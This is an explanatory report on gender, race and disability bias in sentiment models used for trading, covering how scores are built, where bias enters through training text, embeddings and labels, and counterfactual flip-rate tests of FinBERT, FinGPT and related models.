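# Bias and fairness risks of sentiment models used in financial markets and trading decisions

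## How a financial text becomes a score, and what counts as bias

Financial sentiment analysis uses software to rate how good or bad a text is for a company, a market or a currency. The texts are mostly news stories, company filings, transcripts of earnings calls and social media posts. The output is usually a number, the sentiment score, which traders and fund managers can use alongside prices and accounts. A program can score everything that appears each day about several thousand listed companies, far more than a person could read.

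Language models now do much of this scoring. They learn from very large amounts of human writing and can pick up associations unrelated to finance. A score might drop because the text calls a chief executive "she" instead of "he", or mentions someone's race or disability. Research on this problem is new. Hadj Kacem, Khanfir and Papadakis (2026) describe their paper, *Towards a More Efficient Bias Detection in Financial Language Models*, as one of the first to test demographic fairness in financial language models, which are trained or adapted on financial text.

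### From headline to trading signal

Take an invented headline: "American carmaker Halden Motors lifts profit forecast, but chief executive says he expects a weaker second half."

A program first collects the text from a news feed, along with its time of publication. The time matters because nobody can trade on a story before it is published. *The New Quant* (2025), a survey of language models in trading, lists accurate timestamps among the basic requirements for any sentiment signal.

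Next, the program has to work out which company the text is about. This is easy for Halden Motors but hard in general. In *When the crowd speaks*, a European Central Bank working paper, Wagner and Metzler turned more than eight million Reddit posts into a daily index of investor mood. They first used fixed rules to spot companies, but the rules kept failing on slang and misspellings. Ford's ticker symbol, for instance, is F, and a rule that searches for it also picks up capital Fs that have nothing to do with the carmaker. They eventually switched to GPT-5.1, a general model from OpenAI, which can use the surrounding words to identify the company.

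Then comes classification. A typical model computes one raw number for each of three classes. Suppose the headline gets 1.4 for positive, 0.8 for neutral and 0.1 for negative. A standard function called softmax turns these into probabilities: it raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each number and divides each result by the sum of all three. Here that gives 0.55, 0.30 and 0.15. The most probable class, positive, becomes the label, and the score is the difference between the two ends:

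score = P(positive) − P(negative) = 0.55 − 0.15 = 0.40

Scores run from −1 to +1. The formula cannot distinguish a bland text (0.10 positive, 0.80 neutral, 0.10 negative) from a sharply mixed one (0.45 positive, 0.10 neutral, 0.45 negative), because both score zero.

Most systems then average the scores for each day. If four other stories about Halden that day score 0.10, −0.20, 0.55 and 0.15, the average for all five is 0.20. Some systems weight the items or adjust the scores against past ones. Wagner and Metzler give more weight to posts with more upvotes and comments, drop posts where the model's confidence score is below 0.7, and compare each day with the previous year.

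The last step turns the average into a signal. A simple rule might be to buy the shares if the average is above 0.15 and sell them if it is below −0.15, so Halden is a buy. In *Integrating Large Language Models and Reinforcement Learning for Sentiment-Driven Quantitative Trading* (2025), FinGPT, an open-source financial language model, processes a summary of each company's news every trading day and produces one signal per company. That signal feeds both fixed trading rules and a program that learns its own rules by trial and error.

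### Three kinds of scorer

The oldest method is the word list. Researchers decide in advance which words are good or bad news, and a program counts them. A list with "lifts" as positive and "weaker" as negative would give the Halden headline a score of zero. Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published the best-known list for finance in 2011, and *The New Quant* still recommends such lists as baselines. They also have an advantage for fairness, because changing "he" to "she" cannot change the score if the list contains no pronouns.

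Fine-tuned classifiers learn from examples instead. FinBERT, the standard one, is based on BERT, Google's general language model. FinBERT's developer trained BERT further on financial text, then on sentences people had marked positive, neutral or negative. The model is small by current standards, with 110 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and it directly produces a probability for each of the three labels.

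Prompted large models get an instruction in ordinary language. Hadj Kacem and colleagues prompted two seven-billion-parameter models, FinGPT and FinMA, to give the sentiment of a statement in one word. To get probabilities as well, they restricted the answer to variants of the three labels and applied softmax to the models' raw scores for those variants. This makes a prompted model's output comparable with FinBERT's, but it requires access to the model's internals.

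Users of commercial models often ask the model for a number. Kadiyala et al. (2025), in *Mamba Outpaces Reformer in Stock Prediction with Sentiments from Top Ten LLMs*, had ten models rate news from 0 to 1 and treated everything from 0.26 to 0.75 as neutral. A number that a model writes on request differs from a probability computed inside it, so a score of 0.7 may mean different things in different systems.

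Larger models generally classify sentiment more accurately. *Hybrid News Sentiment Engine* (2026), summarising earlier benchmarks, reports an F1 score, which penalises both missed and false labels, of roughly 85–87% for FinBERT. It reports 90–93% accuracy for GPT-4, now an old model, at 300 to 500 times the cost per document. Wagner and Metzler found that FinBERT marked far more Reddit post titles neutral than GPT-4o did, because it missed irony and slang.

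A model that classifies sentiment well does not necessarily predict prices well. *Inside the Trading Loop* (2026) checked whether positive and negative labels matched the direction of later share returns. A language model, a word list and FinBERT were each right between 49% and 50% of the time, while always guessing "up" was right 51% to 54% of the time. Wagner and Metzler found more encouraging results. Rises in their Reddit index tended to precede higher market prices the next day, especially in falling markets. Their result concerns whole markets rather than single shares, which may explain some of the difference. A sentiment score on its own still looks like a weak signal, and the firms that use one presumably combine it with much other information.

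### How widely traders use the scores

Nobody has a good count of how many financial firms use sentiment analysis. Official surveys mostly cover AI in general, and the one that covered sentiment analysis by name is two years old. IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, ran it in 2024 and published the results in *Artificial Intelligence in Capital Markets* (2025). Of 30 regulators and self-regulatory bodies, 43.3% saw sentiment analysis in use in their markets or expected it soon. Of 184 industry respondents, 16.3% reported current or near-term use of their own. Both figures can be right, since a regulator can report use even if only one firm in its country uses sentiment analysis.

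More recent surveys show a lot of text processing and fairly little automated trading. *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026), by the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, covers about 730 firms surveyed in late 2025, which described 836 uses of AI. About 18% of these uses involved language processing, but only 10 were algorithmic trading, 3 high-frequency trading and 19 portfolio optimisation. These numbers could understate what large traders do, because a third of the firms had ten or fewer staff and the counts don't reflect the money behind each use.

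*AI in the Dutch asset management sector* (2026), a survey by the Dutch markets regulator AFM, found that 53% of 323 firms used AI or planned to within a year, and 80% of those used language processing. Among the proprietary traders in that group, which trade with their own money, 62% used AI to predict prices. The survey did not measure how many of those predictions draw on text. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, found that 48% of respondents in advanced economies and 35% in emerging ones had AI for trading and portfolio intelligence at the pilot stage or beyond.

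At most asset managers, a biased score probably reaches an analyst first, and it goes straight into an order only at a minority of firms, though the sources here don't support a precise figure. InvestmentNews' *Most asset managers are using AI* (2026) reports a survey of 131 managers by the consultancy Mercer, in which 55% used AI in the investment process of at least one strategy, but there was little use of it in trade execution. Lloyds Bank's *Seven in 10 asset managers now use AI* quotes a fund manager, Chris Ellis-Thomas, who uses AI sentiment analysis of news to help judge how much risk to take. It also describes a model at the investment firm Aberdeen that scores central bank speeches and could serve as a trading input. NBER's *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* estimates that funds openly marketing themselves as using AI held roughly 1.2% to 1.4% of US hedge fund assets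 in 2022–2024.

### What counts as bias

The usual test for demographic bias compares a counterfactual pair, two texts that differ only in an identity term. Suppose we change "he" to "she" in the Halden headline and the model's probabilities become 0.48, 0.33 and 0.19. The score falls from 0.40 to 0.29. The profit forecast is the same in both versions, so the change of pronoun caused the drop.

The label is still "positive", however. Hadj Kacem and colleagues count a pair as biased only when the label flips, which happened in 0.58% to 6.05% of pairs with one changed attribute, depending on the model. Flips are easy to count, but they are a crude measure because a text balanced between positive and neutral can flip when the score changes by 0.02, while a strongly positive text can lose 0.40 and keep its label. They therefore also measure how far the probabilities move, which is the more relevant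 measure for a trading system that uses the score.

Because the daily score is an average, the effect of a 0.11 drop depends on how many stories it affects. If only one of Halden's five stories loses 0.11, the average falls from 0.20 to about 0.18 and the shares are still a buy. If all five mention the chief executive and lose 0.11, the average falls to 0.09 and there is no longer a buy signal.

A second definition of bias compares error rates between groups. For example, a model might misclassify 12% of 1,000 correctly labelled headlines about firms run by men and 18% of 1,000 about firms run by women. The model would be biased by this definition, but a pair test could miss it. Journalists may write about the two groups of firms in different words, and the model may handle one style worse even if it doesn't react to pronouns. A word list can also produce unequal error rates in this way.

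A model can also react to gender without any difference in error rates. If changing "he" to "she" flips 60 labels in 1,000, 30 from right to wrong and 30 from wrong to right, both versions of the text have the same error rate. Error rates also depend on someone supplying the correct labels. If the people who wrote the labels rated firms run by women too negatively, a model that copies them will look accurate for everyone.

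Many mistakes have nothing to do with identity. Wagner and Metzler ran GPT-5.1 ten more times on 73,669 posts, with the same prompt and settings, and the sentiment label matched the original run in 88.9% of comparisons. Nearly all the disagreements involved the neutral class; reversals between positive and negative made up about 0.5%. With a model like that, about one label in nine changes even when the text stays the same, so a label that flips after a pronoun swap is weak evidence of bias unless the tester has also rerun the original. Hadj Kacem and colleagues avoid this problem by making their models always choose the most probable answer. Even then, it would help to know how often a harmless edit, such as changing "Tuesday" to "Wednesday", flips a label.

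In finance, "bias" often has another meaning. Kong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration*, discuss five biases in financial uses of language models, none of them demographic. The best known is look-ahead bias, where a test on past data uses information that nobody had at the time. A model trained on text up to 2024 may "predict" the markets of 2018 well because its training data included what happened next. Later information can also enter through a web search that returns pages edited after the event. Only 26.8% of the 164 papers they reviewed acknowledge the issue. Look-ahead bias makes a strategy look better in testing than it will be in use. Unlike a model's reaction to pronouns, it disappears in live trading.

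### When identity is relevant

The pair test assumes that changing the word should not change the score. That assumption is safe for "he" and "she", but not for "American carmaker" and "Chinese carmaker", because the two firms may face different tariffs, earn in different currencies and run different risks of sanctions. A model that scored them identically might be leaving out relevant information.

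A workable test is whether the change would alter a well-informed forecast of the firm's results. The examples below include several kinds of swap that Hadj Kacem and colleagues made.

| Change in the text | Would a well-informed forecast move? |
|---|---|
| The chief executive is "she", not "he" | No |
| A Chinese analyst, not an American one, comments on the firm | No |
| "Man" becomes "autistic man" | No, though the added word also makes the sentence unusual, which could move a score by itself |
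| "CEO" becomes "assistant" | Yes: an assistant's view of next year's profit carries much less information |
| The firm is Chinese, not American | Often |

Some of the pairs that Hadj Kacem and colleagues count as biased are not biased by this standard. In their word list, they class "CEO" and "assistant" as a gender swap because of stereotypes about the two jobs, and they place nationality under race.

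The test specifies a "well-informed" forecaster because a pronoun can help predict results when the forecaster knows little else about the company. Suppose women more often take over companies that are already in trouble. "She" would then predict worse results across a large set of headlines, and someone could defend the lower score as sound statistics. But a forecaster who already has the company's accounts learns nothing more from the pronoun.

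"Results" can mean a company's share price or its sales and costs. A trader cares about the share price, and if other investors mark down companies run by women, a model that does the same might predict prices better. The model is still biased under this test, because it gives a company run by a woman a lower score when sales and costs are the same. The trader may well make money from this bias, which is a reason not to expect the market to remove it unaided.

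Nationality is still hard to judge because it can be financially relevant without justifying a large change in score. One way to narrow down the cause of a gap is to state the same financial facts in both versions of the text, including where the firm sells, which currency it earns, and whether any tariff or sanction applies to it. If the Chinese firm still scores lower, tariffs and sanctions cannot explain the gap.

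## How identity comes to affect the score

If a sentiment model lowers a company's score because a headline says "she", it has learned that link from data rather than from a rule someone wrote. Developers train the model first on general text, then on examples labelled either by people or from share prices. Each kind of data can introduce its own bias.

### General training text

Models are first trained partly on news, which features men far more than women. The Global Media Monitoring Project sampled one day's news around the world for *GMMP 2025 Key Findings* (2025). Women were 26% of the people seen, heard or spoken about in print and broadcast, up only two points in about 15 years. The gap can be wider in business coverage. BusinessNow's *Men five times more likely to be featured in Malta's business and finance news* reports a study of Maltese news portals in which women made up 16%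 of mentions in business and finance stories.

When women appear less often in the training text, the model has fewer examples of "she" next to "chief executive", so a few negative stories have a larger effect on how it scores them. The shortage doesn't by itself lower women's scores.

Studies disagree on whether news coverage of women is more negative than coverage of men. *taz2024full* (2025) covers 44 years of the German newspaper taz and finds slightly more negative sentiment towards women throughout. *Time to Tell a Different Story*, by the search firm Russell Reynolds Associates, analysed more than 20,000 articles about almost 750 chief executives. According to Personnel Today's *Women CEOs face higher levels of scrutiny, bias and double standards*, 28% of the stories about women's departures were negative, against 18% for men. But *Better in the Shadows* (Smith, Chown and Gaughan,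 2021) scored headlines about new chief executives with the Loughran–McDonald word list and found that those about women were slightly less negative.

Language models reproduce differences in how people write about men and women. For *How The Story Gets Told*, Russell Reynolds Associates collected over 8,000 AI responses about chief executives and confirmed gender bias in 18% of them. Of the biased statements, 94% were about women. Most were neutral or positive in tone and differed in how they framed the person's leadership, so much of this bias might not show up in a sentiment score.

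### Word embeddings and the FCA pilot study

A model represents each word as a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. A set of these vectors is called an embedding. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors, so "profit" ends up near "earnings". The usual measure of similarity is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. If writers often use "nurse" near "she", the vectors will also reflect that association.

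Dwyer, Francis and Tyagi (2025), in *A Pilot Study into Bias in Natural Language Processing*, looked for such patterns while working at the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). They took six general embeddings (GloVe, word2vec, spaCy, BERT, SBERT and GPT-2), kept the 58,264 words common to all six, and tested six characteristics: gender, ethnicity, age, disability, region and socioeconomic background. All six embeddings are old by current standards, and none is a financial sentiment model, though FinBERT is based on BERT.

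The researchers began with 95 analogies such as "man is to educated as woman is to …". The program takes the vector for "educated", subtracts "man", adds "woman" and picks the nearest word. GloVe completed "able is to finance as disabled is to …" with "welfare". They judged about 15% of all answers biased. Finance words such as "invest" produced fewer biased answers than social qualities did, but 68% of the analogies with "senior" were biased, which is a concern for headlines about executives.

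The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) compares groups of words instead of single ones. Let X and Y be two sets of identity words, say male and female, and A and B two sets of attribute words, say work and family. Each identity word w gets a score:

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over all a in A − mean of cos(w, b) over all b in B

The test then compares the two identity groups:

s(X, Y, A, B) = sum of s(x, A, B) over all x in X − sum of s(y, A, B) over all y in Y

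Suppose "he" has an average similarity of 0.30 with the work words and 0.20 with the family words, while "she" has 0.22 and 0.28. Then "he" scores 0.10, "she" scores −0.06, and the gap is 0.16. To check whether chance could produce the gap, the tester shuffles the identity words between the two groups many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a more extreme result.

Dwyer and colleagues tested six embeddings for ten stereotypes they expected to find. Five embeddings linked socioeconomic background to wealth, which is unsurprising because words such as "rich" and "affluent" appear in both lists. Three linked socioeconomic background to education. GloVe and word2vec placed words such as "migrant" and "immigrant" closer to risk-taking than to caution, and word2vec and SBERT linked age to responsibility.

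They reported no significant result in any embedding for the other six:

- gender and seniority
- gender and work or family
- disability and health
- disability and risk
- age and health
- region and income

It is odd that Dwyer and colleagues found no link between gender and work, because the inventors of WEAT had found a strong one in the same word2vec embedding. Dwyer's team suspects that the choice of words explains the difference, since the original test used male and female names and theirs used words like "he" and "she".

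Their appendix suggests another explanation. For disability and health in GloVe, it gives an effect size of −1.75 on a scale from −2 to 2, with a p-value of 1.00. A p-value that high means that practically every shuffle gave a higher number, as happens when a one-sided test is run in the wrong direction, so it doesn't show that there was no association. Gender and work shows a milder form of this pattern, with effects of about −0.5 and p-values above 0.99 in GloVe, word2vec and spaCy. The appendix lists "woman" before "man", so a minus sign would mean that women's words sit further from work. The main text names men first, which would reverse that reading, so the direction of the association is unclear. Either way, the study is only weak evidence that these embeddings lack gender stereotypes. The appendix also shows a significant link between disability and risk in GPT-2 (p = 0.02), although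 the main text lists that stereotype as absent.

Direct Bias measures how strongly a word's vector reflects a characteristic such as gender. The tester subtracts the vectors of matched pairs ("man" minus "woman", "he" minus "she") and uses principal component analysis to find the direction that best fits the differences. A word's Direct Bias is its cosine similarity with that direction. In GloVe, "colonel" was the second most male word and "ballerina" the eighth most female. In BERT and GPT-2, most of the top words made no sense. GPT-2's top words for disability, for example, included "quartered" and "excavators". These two models represent a word according to its sentence, but the researchers gave them words in isolation. The directions also fit poorly, and outside GPT-2 none explained more than 40% of the variation between pairs.

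Hard Debiasing removes the bias direction from the vectors of neutral words. If g is the gender direction, with length 1, and v is the vector for a neutral word such as "doctor", the new vector is v − (v·g)g, which has no gender component. The method also moves "he" and "she" so that each neutral word is equally far from both. Dwyer and colleagues applied it to each of the six characteristics in turn. Average Direct Bias fell close to zero except in BERT and GPT-2. A drop is expected because the method removes the component that Direct Bias measures. Most of the significant WEAT associations also shrank, but the one between age and responsibility in SBERT grew.

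The analogies got worse:

| Characteristic | Biased answers before | Biased answers after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disability | 28 | 78 | +50 |
| Socioeconomic background | 19 | 54 | +35 |
| Ethnicity | 10 | 32 | +22 |
| Region | 8 | 17 | +9 |
| Age | 7 | 10 | +3 |
| Gender | 15 | 14 | −1 |

Part of the rise comes from damage to the vectors. After debiasing, spaCy returned "unemployed" for ten of the 15 analogies about rich and poor, and nonsensical results became more common in all six embeddings.

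Hard Debiasing also left much of the gender information in place. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the debiased vectors of 1,000 of GloVe's 5,000 most gendered words. It predicted the original gender association of the other 4,000 with 92% accuracy. Across all embeddings and characteristics, accuracy never fell below 77%. The vector for "nurse" may no longer be closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to the vectors of other words that were once closer to "she". A sentiment classifier built on such vectors could learn the same pattern.

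The pilot study didn't test a sentiment score or any outcome for customers, so it can't show how much a score would move or in which direction. It cites a 2022 analysis of GloVe in which words associated with women were more positive in tone, while those associated with men conveyed more dominance. Tests on vectors have since become less common, partly because they need access to a model's internals, as Gupta, Venkit and colleagues (2023) note in *Sociodemographic Bias in Language Models*. Researchers now mostly compare outputs. The label flips that Hadj Kacem and colleagues counted in financial models are more direct evidence than the FCA's vectors.

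### Human labels and fine-tuning

FinBERT learned to classify sentiment from the Financial PhraseBank, a set of about 5,000 sentences, mostly from news about northeastern Europe. *FinMarBa* (Lefort, Benhamou et al., 2025) describes the annotators as ten master's students and three researchers. According to *Reasoning or Overthinking* (2025), they were told to rate each sentence by the short-term share-price reaction they expected. An unprejudiced annotator might therefore rate a story about a woman lower because they expected other investors to do so, though it is unknown whether any did.

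The raters in *Measuring Sentiment News with Transformer-Based Language Models* (2026) judged the tone and emotional content of articles and ignored the economic substance. This avoids guesses about investors, but if journalists describe women more harshly than men, the model will learn that harshness even from accurate labels.

Fine-tuning on such labels can also create an unintended link between identity and sentiment. About 12% of PhraseBank sentences are negative. If only 40 sentences in a similar set mentioned a woman, and 12 of those (30%) were negative because two of the companies had a bad year, the model could learn to treat "she" as a mild sign of bad news. Work at Lund University on company and country names also points to fine-tuning as a source of bias.

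### Labels made from share prices

Some developers let the market supply the labels. Lefort and colleagues labelled 61,252 headlines this way:

1. GPT-4 extracts headlines from Bloomberg's daily market summaries for 2010 to 2024.
2. GPT-4 lists the shares, indices or other assets that each headline concerns.
3. A program looks up how much each asset's price changed the day after publication.
4. The program compares that change with the asset's daily changes over the previous five years. Above the 60th percentile the headline counts as positive, below the 30th as negative, and in between as neutral.

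*Market-Derived Financial Sentiment Analysis* (2025) applies a similar idea to tweets about cryptocurrencies, with cut-offs that depend on how volatile prices have been.

Lefort and colleagues say that their method eliminates human bias. It removes the annotators' bias, but prices can still reflect the prejudices of the investors who buy and sell. They also cite as a strength that 42% of the dataset's labels are positive, in line with the market's long-run rise. A cut-off at the 60th percentile would make roughly 40% of labels positive anyway.

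Suppose investors mark Halden Motors down by 2% when it appoints a woman as chief executive, but would have left the price unchanged for a man with the same record. If the labels depend on where the price change falls between Halden's 30th percentile (−0.4%) and its 60th (0.3%), the headline about the woman is labelled "negative" and the one about the man would be "neutral". With enough headlines like these, the model can match its labels better by lowering the score for female names and pronouns. As long as investors keep behaving the same way, this bias will improve the model's results in tests on later prices, so those tests won't expose it.

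Labels for individual companies carry more of this risk than labels for whole markets. Many headlines in the FinMarBa dataset concern whole markets, so it is probably not the worst case.

### How share prices react to new chief executives

The risk is real only if investors mark down firms that appoint women. Lee and James reported in 2007 that firms appointing women traded at an average discount of 2.5% after the announcement. Smith and colleagues checked this with a much larger sample of 8,179 appointments at listed US firms between 2000 and 2016, including 94 of women. They measured the abnormal return, the part of a share's return that a standard pricing model doesn't predict, over three days around each announcement.

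They found no penalty on average. They estimated a premium of 0.38 percentage points for women, with a margin of error of about 1.2 points. That estimate is imprecise, but it is hard to reconcile with a discount of 2.5%. Deeb's thesis on women executives likewise found no significant average reaction in share or bond prices.

The average combines different results for appointments with heavy and light press coverage. Women's appointments drew over three times as many articles as men's. Heavy coverage was associated with lower returns for women's appointments and higher returns for men's, while women's appointments with little coverage brought a premium in returns. Smith and colleagues think publicity makes investors consider how others will react, so even unprejudiced investors sell if they expect others to be prejudiced. The sample included only 94 women, so the difference by coverage is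 less certain than the average result, though it held when they matched each woman's appointment to a similar man's.

For a model trained on price labels, the difference between heavily and lightly covered appointments may matter more than the average reaction, because each training example is usually a headline, not an appointment. If one woman's appointment gets 30 headlines and a 2% fall, and another's gets 2 headlines and a 2% rise, the average reaction is zero, but 30 of the 32 training examples are negative. The model could learn a penalty for women that doesn't exist on average across firms. It would also miss any recovery that comes after the next-day label is fixed. Northwestern University's *Media attention drives market bias toward new female CEOs* (2021) notes that the discounts for the most heavily covered women later reversed, long after that point.

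Two other findings complicate the labels. *Strength in numbers or guilt by association* (Dixon-Fowler, Ellstrand and Johnson, 2013) found that a woman's appointment can move the shares of other firms led by women, so a fall in price may affect companies the story doesn't mention. Firms also appear to manage how they announce appointments. *Is a CEO announcement just news* (Huntsman School of Business, 2025) describes research on Fortune 1000 announcements from 1972 to 2020. Firms appointing women more often released the news after trading hours, gave longer notice and put extra material in the press release, and these tactics were associated with better share-price reactions. Both the text and the timing of the label can therefore differ by gender before any model processes them.

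Studies of how investors react to the appointment of Black chief executives contradict each other. Gligor, Novicevic and colleagues (2021), in *Examining investor reactions to appointments of Black top management executives and CEOs*, found an average abnormal return of about −4%. Jeong, Mooney and colleagues (2023), in *How do investors really react to the appointment of Black CEOs*, used a similar period and method and found +3.1%, or +2.0% after dealing with outliers. *A Reinvestigation of the Stock Price Reactions to Announcements of Black Top Executive Appointments* (2023) found a positive mean but a negligible median, and no effect after further controls. A few extreme cases probably drive the averages. A model trained on these events could learn a bonus or a penalty for Black chief executives, depending on which events its dataset included.

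### Dialect and non-native English

On social media, the writer's identity can also affect the score. African American English, for example, has its own grammar. "They be beating estimates" means that a company regularly beats estimates, and "ain't nobody selling" means that nobody is selling. A model loses the meaning "regularly" if it changes the first to "they are beating estimates", and it reverses the meaning of the second if it treats the two negatives as cancelling out.

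The best-known evidence concerns general chatbots. Dwyer and colleagues cite a 2024 finding that chatbots interpreted queries in African American English more negatively than queries in Standard American English. Those models are now out of date, but the problem seems to persist in newer ones. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports the kind of rewriting described above, and *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) reports that the bias grows when a model compares texts directly. Neither result concerns financial sentiment scores, so the size of the effect on a market index is unknown.

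Non-native English raises a similar problem, though there is even less evidence about its effect. An investor who writes "the results are not so good" may be translating a phrase that means "bad" in her own language. Human labels won't necessarily correct for this. *Measuring Sentiment News with Transformer-Based Language Models*, for example, used only raters in the UK or US whose first language was English.

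Confidence filters, like the one in Wagner and Metzler's Reddit index, could add to the effect. If the model assigns lower confidence to posts with unfamiliar grammar, the filter will drop more posts by people who write in dialect or in a second language, even when the model would have scored those posts correctly.

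## Tests that change gender, race and body terms in financial news

*Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2018) was the first study to use counterfactual pairs on a large scale, but it tested general software rather than financial models.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad built 8,640 short English sentences from 11 templates, such as "The conversation with [person] was heartbreaking". They replaced "[person]" with either a first name common among African Americans or European Americans, or a phrase such as "my daughter" or "my son". Fifty teams were competing at the time to write software that rates the emotion in tweets from 0 to 1. The researchers gave these teams the sentences as a second test set and explained the purpose only after the competition.

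The teams submitted 219 systems, 36 of which rated how positive a text was. Of these, 22 gave consistently higher scores to sentences about women, 9 gave higher scores to sentences about men, and 5 showed no significant difference. Twenty-nine gave higher scores to sentences with European American names, 4 to sentences with African American names, and 3 to neither. The average differences were small, at most 0.03, though the largest difference for a single pair of sentences was 0.34.

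A system could pass this test and still be very sensitive to gender. Among the 46 systems that rated anger, 12 showed no significant gender difference, yet their scores changed by about 0.04 per pair on average, more than twice as much as the other systems' scores. The increases and decreases cancelled out, so a large reaction to a changed word doesn't always mean that one group does worse.

The 2018 systems are long out of date, but researchers still use the sentences. Kumar, Urlana and colleagues (2025) tested four small open language models on these sentences and five other test sets in *No LLM is Free From Bias*, and found some form of bias in every model. None of this work concerns financial text.

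### How the financial test worked

In March 2026, Hadj Kacem and colleagues applied the method to finance. They took 16,969 sentences from 15 years of US financial news and changed the identity terms using HInter, a tool that Souani, Soremekun and colleagues (2025) developed to find bias that appears when two characteristics change at once.

HInter has a dictionary of identity terms and their replacements. It draws on the Social Bias Inference Corpus, a collection of social media posts that people annotated for offensive implications, so nobody designed it with finance in mind. The tool looks for dictionary terms in a sentence, replaces them, and checks that the grammatical structure survives. It covers three attributes:

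- gender, as when "he" becomes "she" or "businessman" becomes "businesswoman"
- race, which includes nationality, as when "Black" becomes "White" or "American" becomes "Chinese"
- body, which covers appearance and disability, as when "man" becomes "autistic man"

The tests replace a term from one of these groups (a one-attribute change) or terms from two of them (a two-attribute change). For example, a two-attribute change turns "He leads the American firm to success" into "She leads the Asian firm to success".

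Hadj Kacem and colleagues report 125,161 pairs in total, but their counts for gender (105,962), race (121,490) and body (22,972) add up to 250,424. That is almost exactly double the total, as would happen if every pair changed two attributes and was counted under both. If so, roughly 102,000 pairs combined gender with race, 19,000 race with body, and 4,000 gender with body. It is unclear how many distinct pairs changed only one attribute.

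Each original sentence also produced more than seven pairs on average. If an original is close to the border between positive and neutral, the label may change in several of its pairs at once. The results therefore provide less information than 125,161 independent tests would.

### Flip rates in five models

Hadj Kacem and colleagues ran the pairs through five financial language models. Three are small classifiers: FinBERT and versions of the general models DeBERTa-v3 and DistilRoBERTa that another developer had fine-tuned on financial news. The other two, FinMA and FinGPT, are prompted models with seven billion parameters.

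| Model | Gender | Race | Body | All one-attribute changes | All two-attribute changes | Two-attribute flips that single changes miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinBERT | 0.69% | 0.25% | 1.89% | 0.58% | 0.75% | 30.34% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.70% | 0.30% | 1.69% | 0.60% | 0.75% | 29.95% |
| DistilRoBERTa | 0.70% | 0.30% | 1.69% | 0.60% | 0.75% | 29.95% |
| FinMA | 2.77% | 3.25% | 9.23% | 3.99% | 3.23% | 4.05% |
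| FinGPT | 6.10% | 6.13% | 5.39% | 6.05% | 5.97% | 31.29% |

The gender, race and body columns give the rates for changes to one attribute. For four of the models, the average of these three rates, weighted by the number of pairs, matches the stated one-attribute total apart from rounding. For FinMA, the weighted average is about 3.6% but the stated total is 3.99%, so one of FinMA's figures is probably wrong.

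The small classifiers changed their prediction on about one pair in 170, and FinGPT on about one in 17. Hadj Kacem and colleagues take this as a reason to prefer small classifiers, which seems premature because they tested only two large models. They also prompted both models in a format from FinMA's developers, and an unfamiliar format could have made FinGPT less stable.

The last column counts two-attribute flips where neither change flips the label by itself. For FinBERT, 0.75% of 125,161 pairs is about 940 flips, and a tester who made only single changes would miss roughly 285 of them. Two small shifts can add up to a flip even if the model has no special prejudice against, say, Asian women. Suppose a text scores 0.48 for positive and 0.43 for neutral, and each change moves 0.02 from positive to neutral. Positive still leads after one change, 0.46 to 0.45, but after both changes neutral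 leads, 0.47 to 0.44, and the label flips.

Flip rates were slightly higher with two attributes changed than with one in the small classifiers, but not in FinMA or FinGPT. For pairs with a body term, FinGPT's rate fell from 5.39% with one change to 2.77% with two. That drop is hard to reconcile with a steady penalty for each group, because two changes that usually pushed the score the same way should produce a clearly higher flip rate than one.

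### A flip can matter less than a change in score

This example uses two invented headlines, one lukewarm and one enthusiastic, and changes "he" to "she" in each. Probabilities are listed in the order positive, neutral, negative.

| Headline | Probabilities with "he" | Probabilities with "she" | Label | Sentiment score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lukewarm | 0.48, 0.42, 0.10 | 0.40, 0.50, 0.10 | Positive, then neutral | 0.38, then 0.30 |
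| Enthusiastic | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | Positive both times | 0.85, then 0.50 |

The lukewarm headline's score falls by only 0.08, but its label changes, so it counts towards the flip rate. The enthusiastic headline's score falls by 0.35, but it keeps its label and is counted as unbiased. A trader whose system uses labels would notice only the first change, even though the second would lower an average of the scores more than four times as much.

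To capture movements like these, Hadj Kacem and colleagues also calculated the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Call the probabilities for the original text P and those for the changed text Q. M is the average of the two, class by class. Then:

JSD(P, Q) = √( ½ × Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ × Σ Q log₂(Q/M) )

The symbol Σ means adding up the results for the three classes. The distance is 0 when the two sets are identical and 1 when they don't overlap.

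For the lukewarm headline, M is 0.44, 0.46 and 0.10. The two sums are:

0.48 × log₂(0.48/0.44) + 0.42 × log₂(0.42/0.46) + 0.10 × log₂(0.10/0.10) ≈ 0.00513

0.40 × log₂(0.40/0.44) + 0.50 × log₂(0.50/0.46) + 0.10 × log₂(0.10/0.10) ≈ 0.00515

Their average is 0.00514, and the distance is the square root of that, about 0.07. For the enthusiastic headline, M is 0.75, 0.175 and 0.075, the sums are about 0.117 and 0.082, and the distance is about 0.32. Ranking the two headlines by distance therefore gives the order a trader would choose, which is the reverse of the order by flip rate.

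The distance is still an imperfect guide to the effect on trading. It has no sign, so a fall in the score and an equal rise can look the same. It can also be large when the score doesn't change. If a mostly neutral text (0.10, 0.80, 0.10) became a sharply mixed one (0.45, 0.10, 0.45), the distance would be 0.63 but the score would stay at zero. A trader would learn more from the average signed change in the score, which Hadj Kacem and colleagues don't report.

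They do give some distances, which they use mainly to reduce the resources needed for testing. For pairs that flipped FinMA's label, the median distance in the small classifiers' probabilities was about 0.023 for one-attribute changes and 0.031 for two-attribute changes. For the other pairs, which were the great majority, the medians were about 0.002 and 0.003, respectively.

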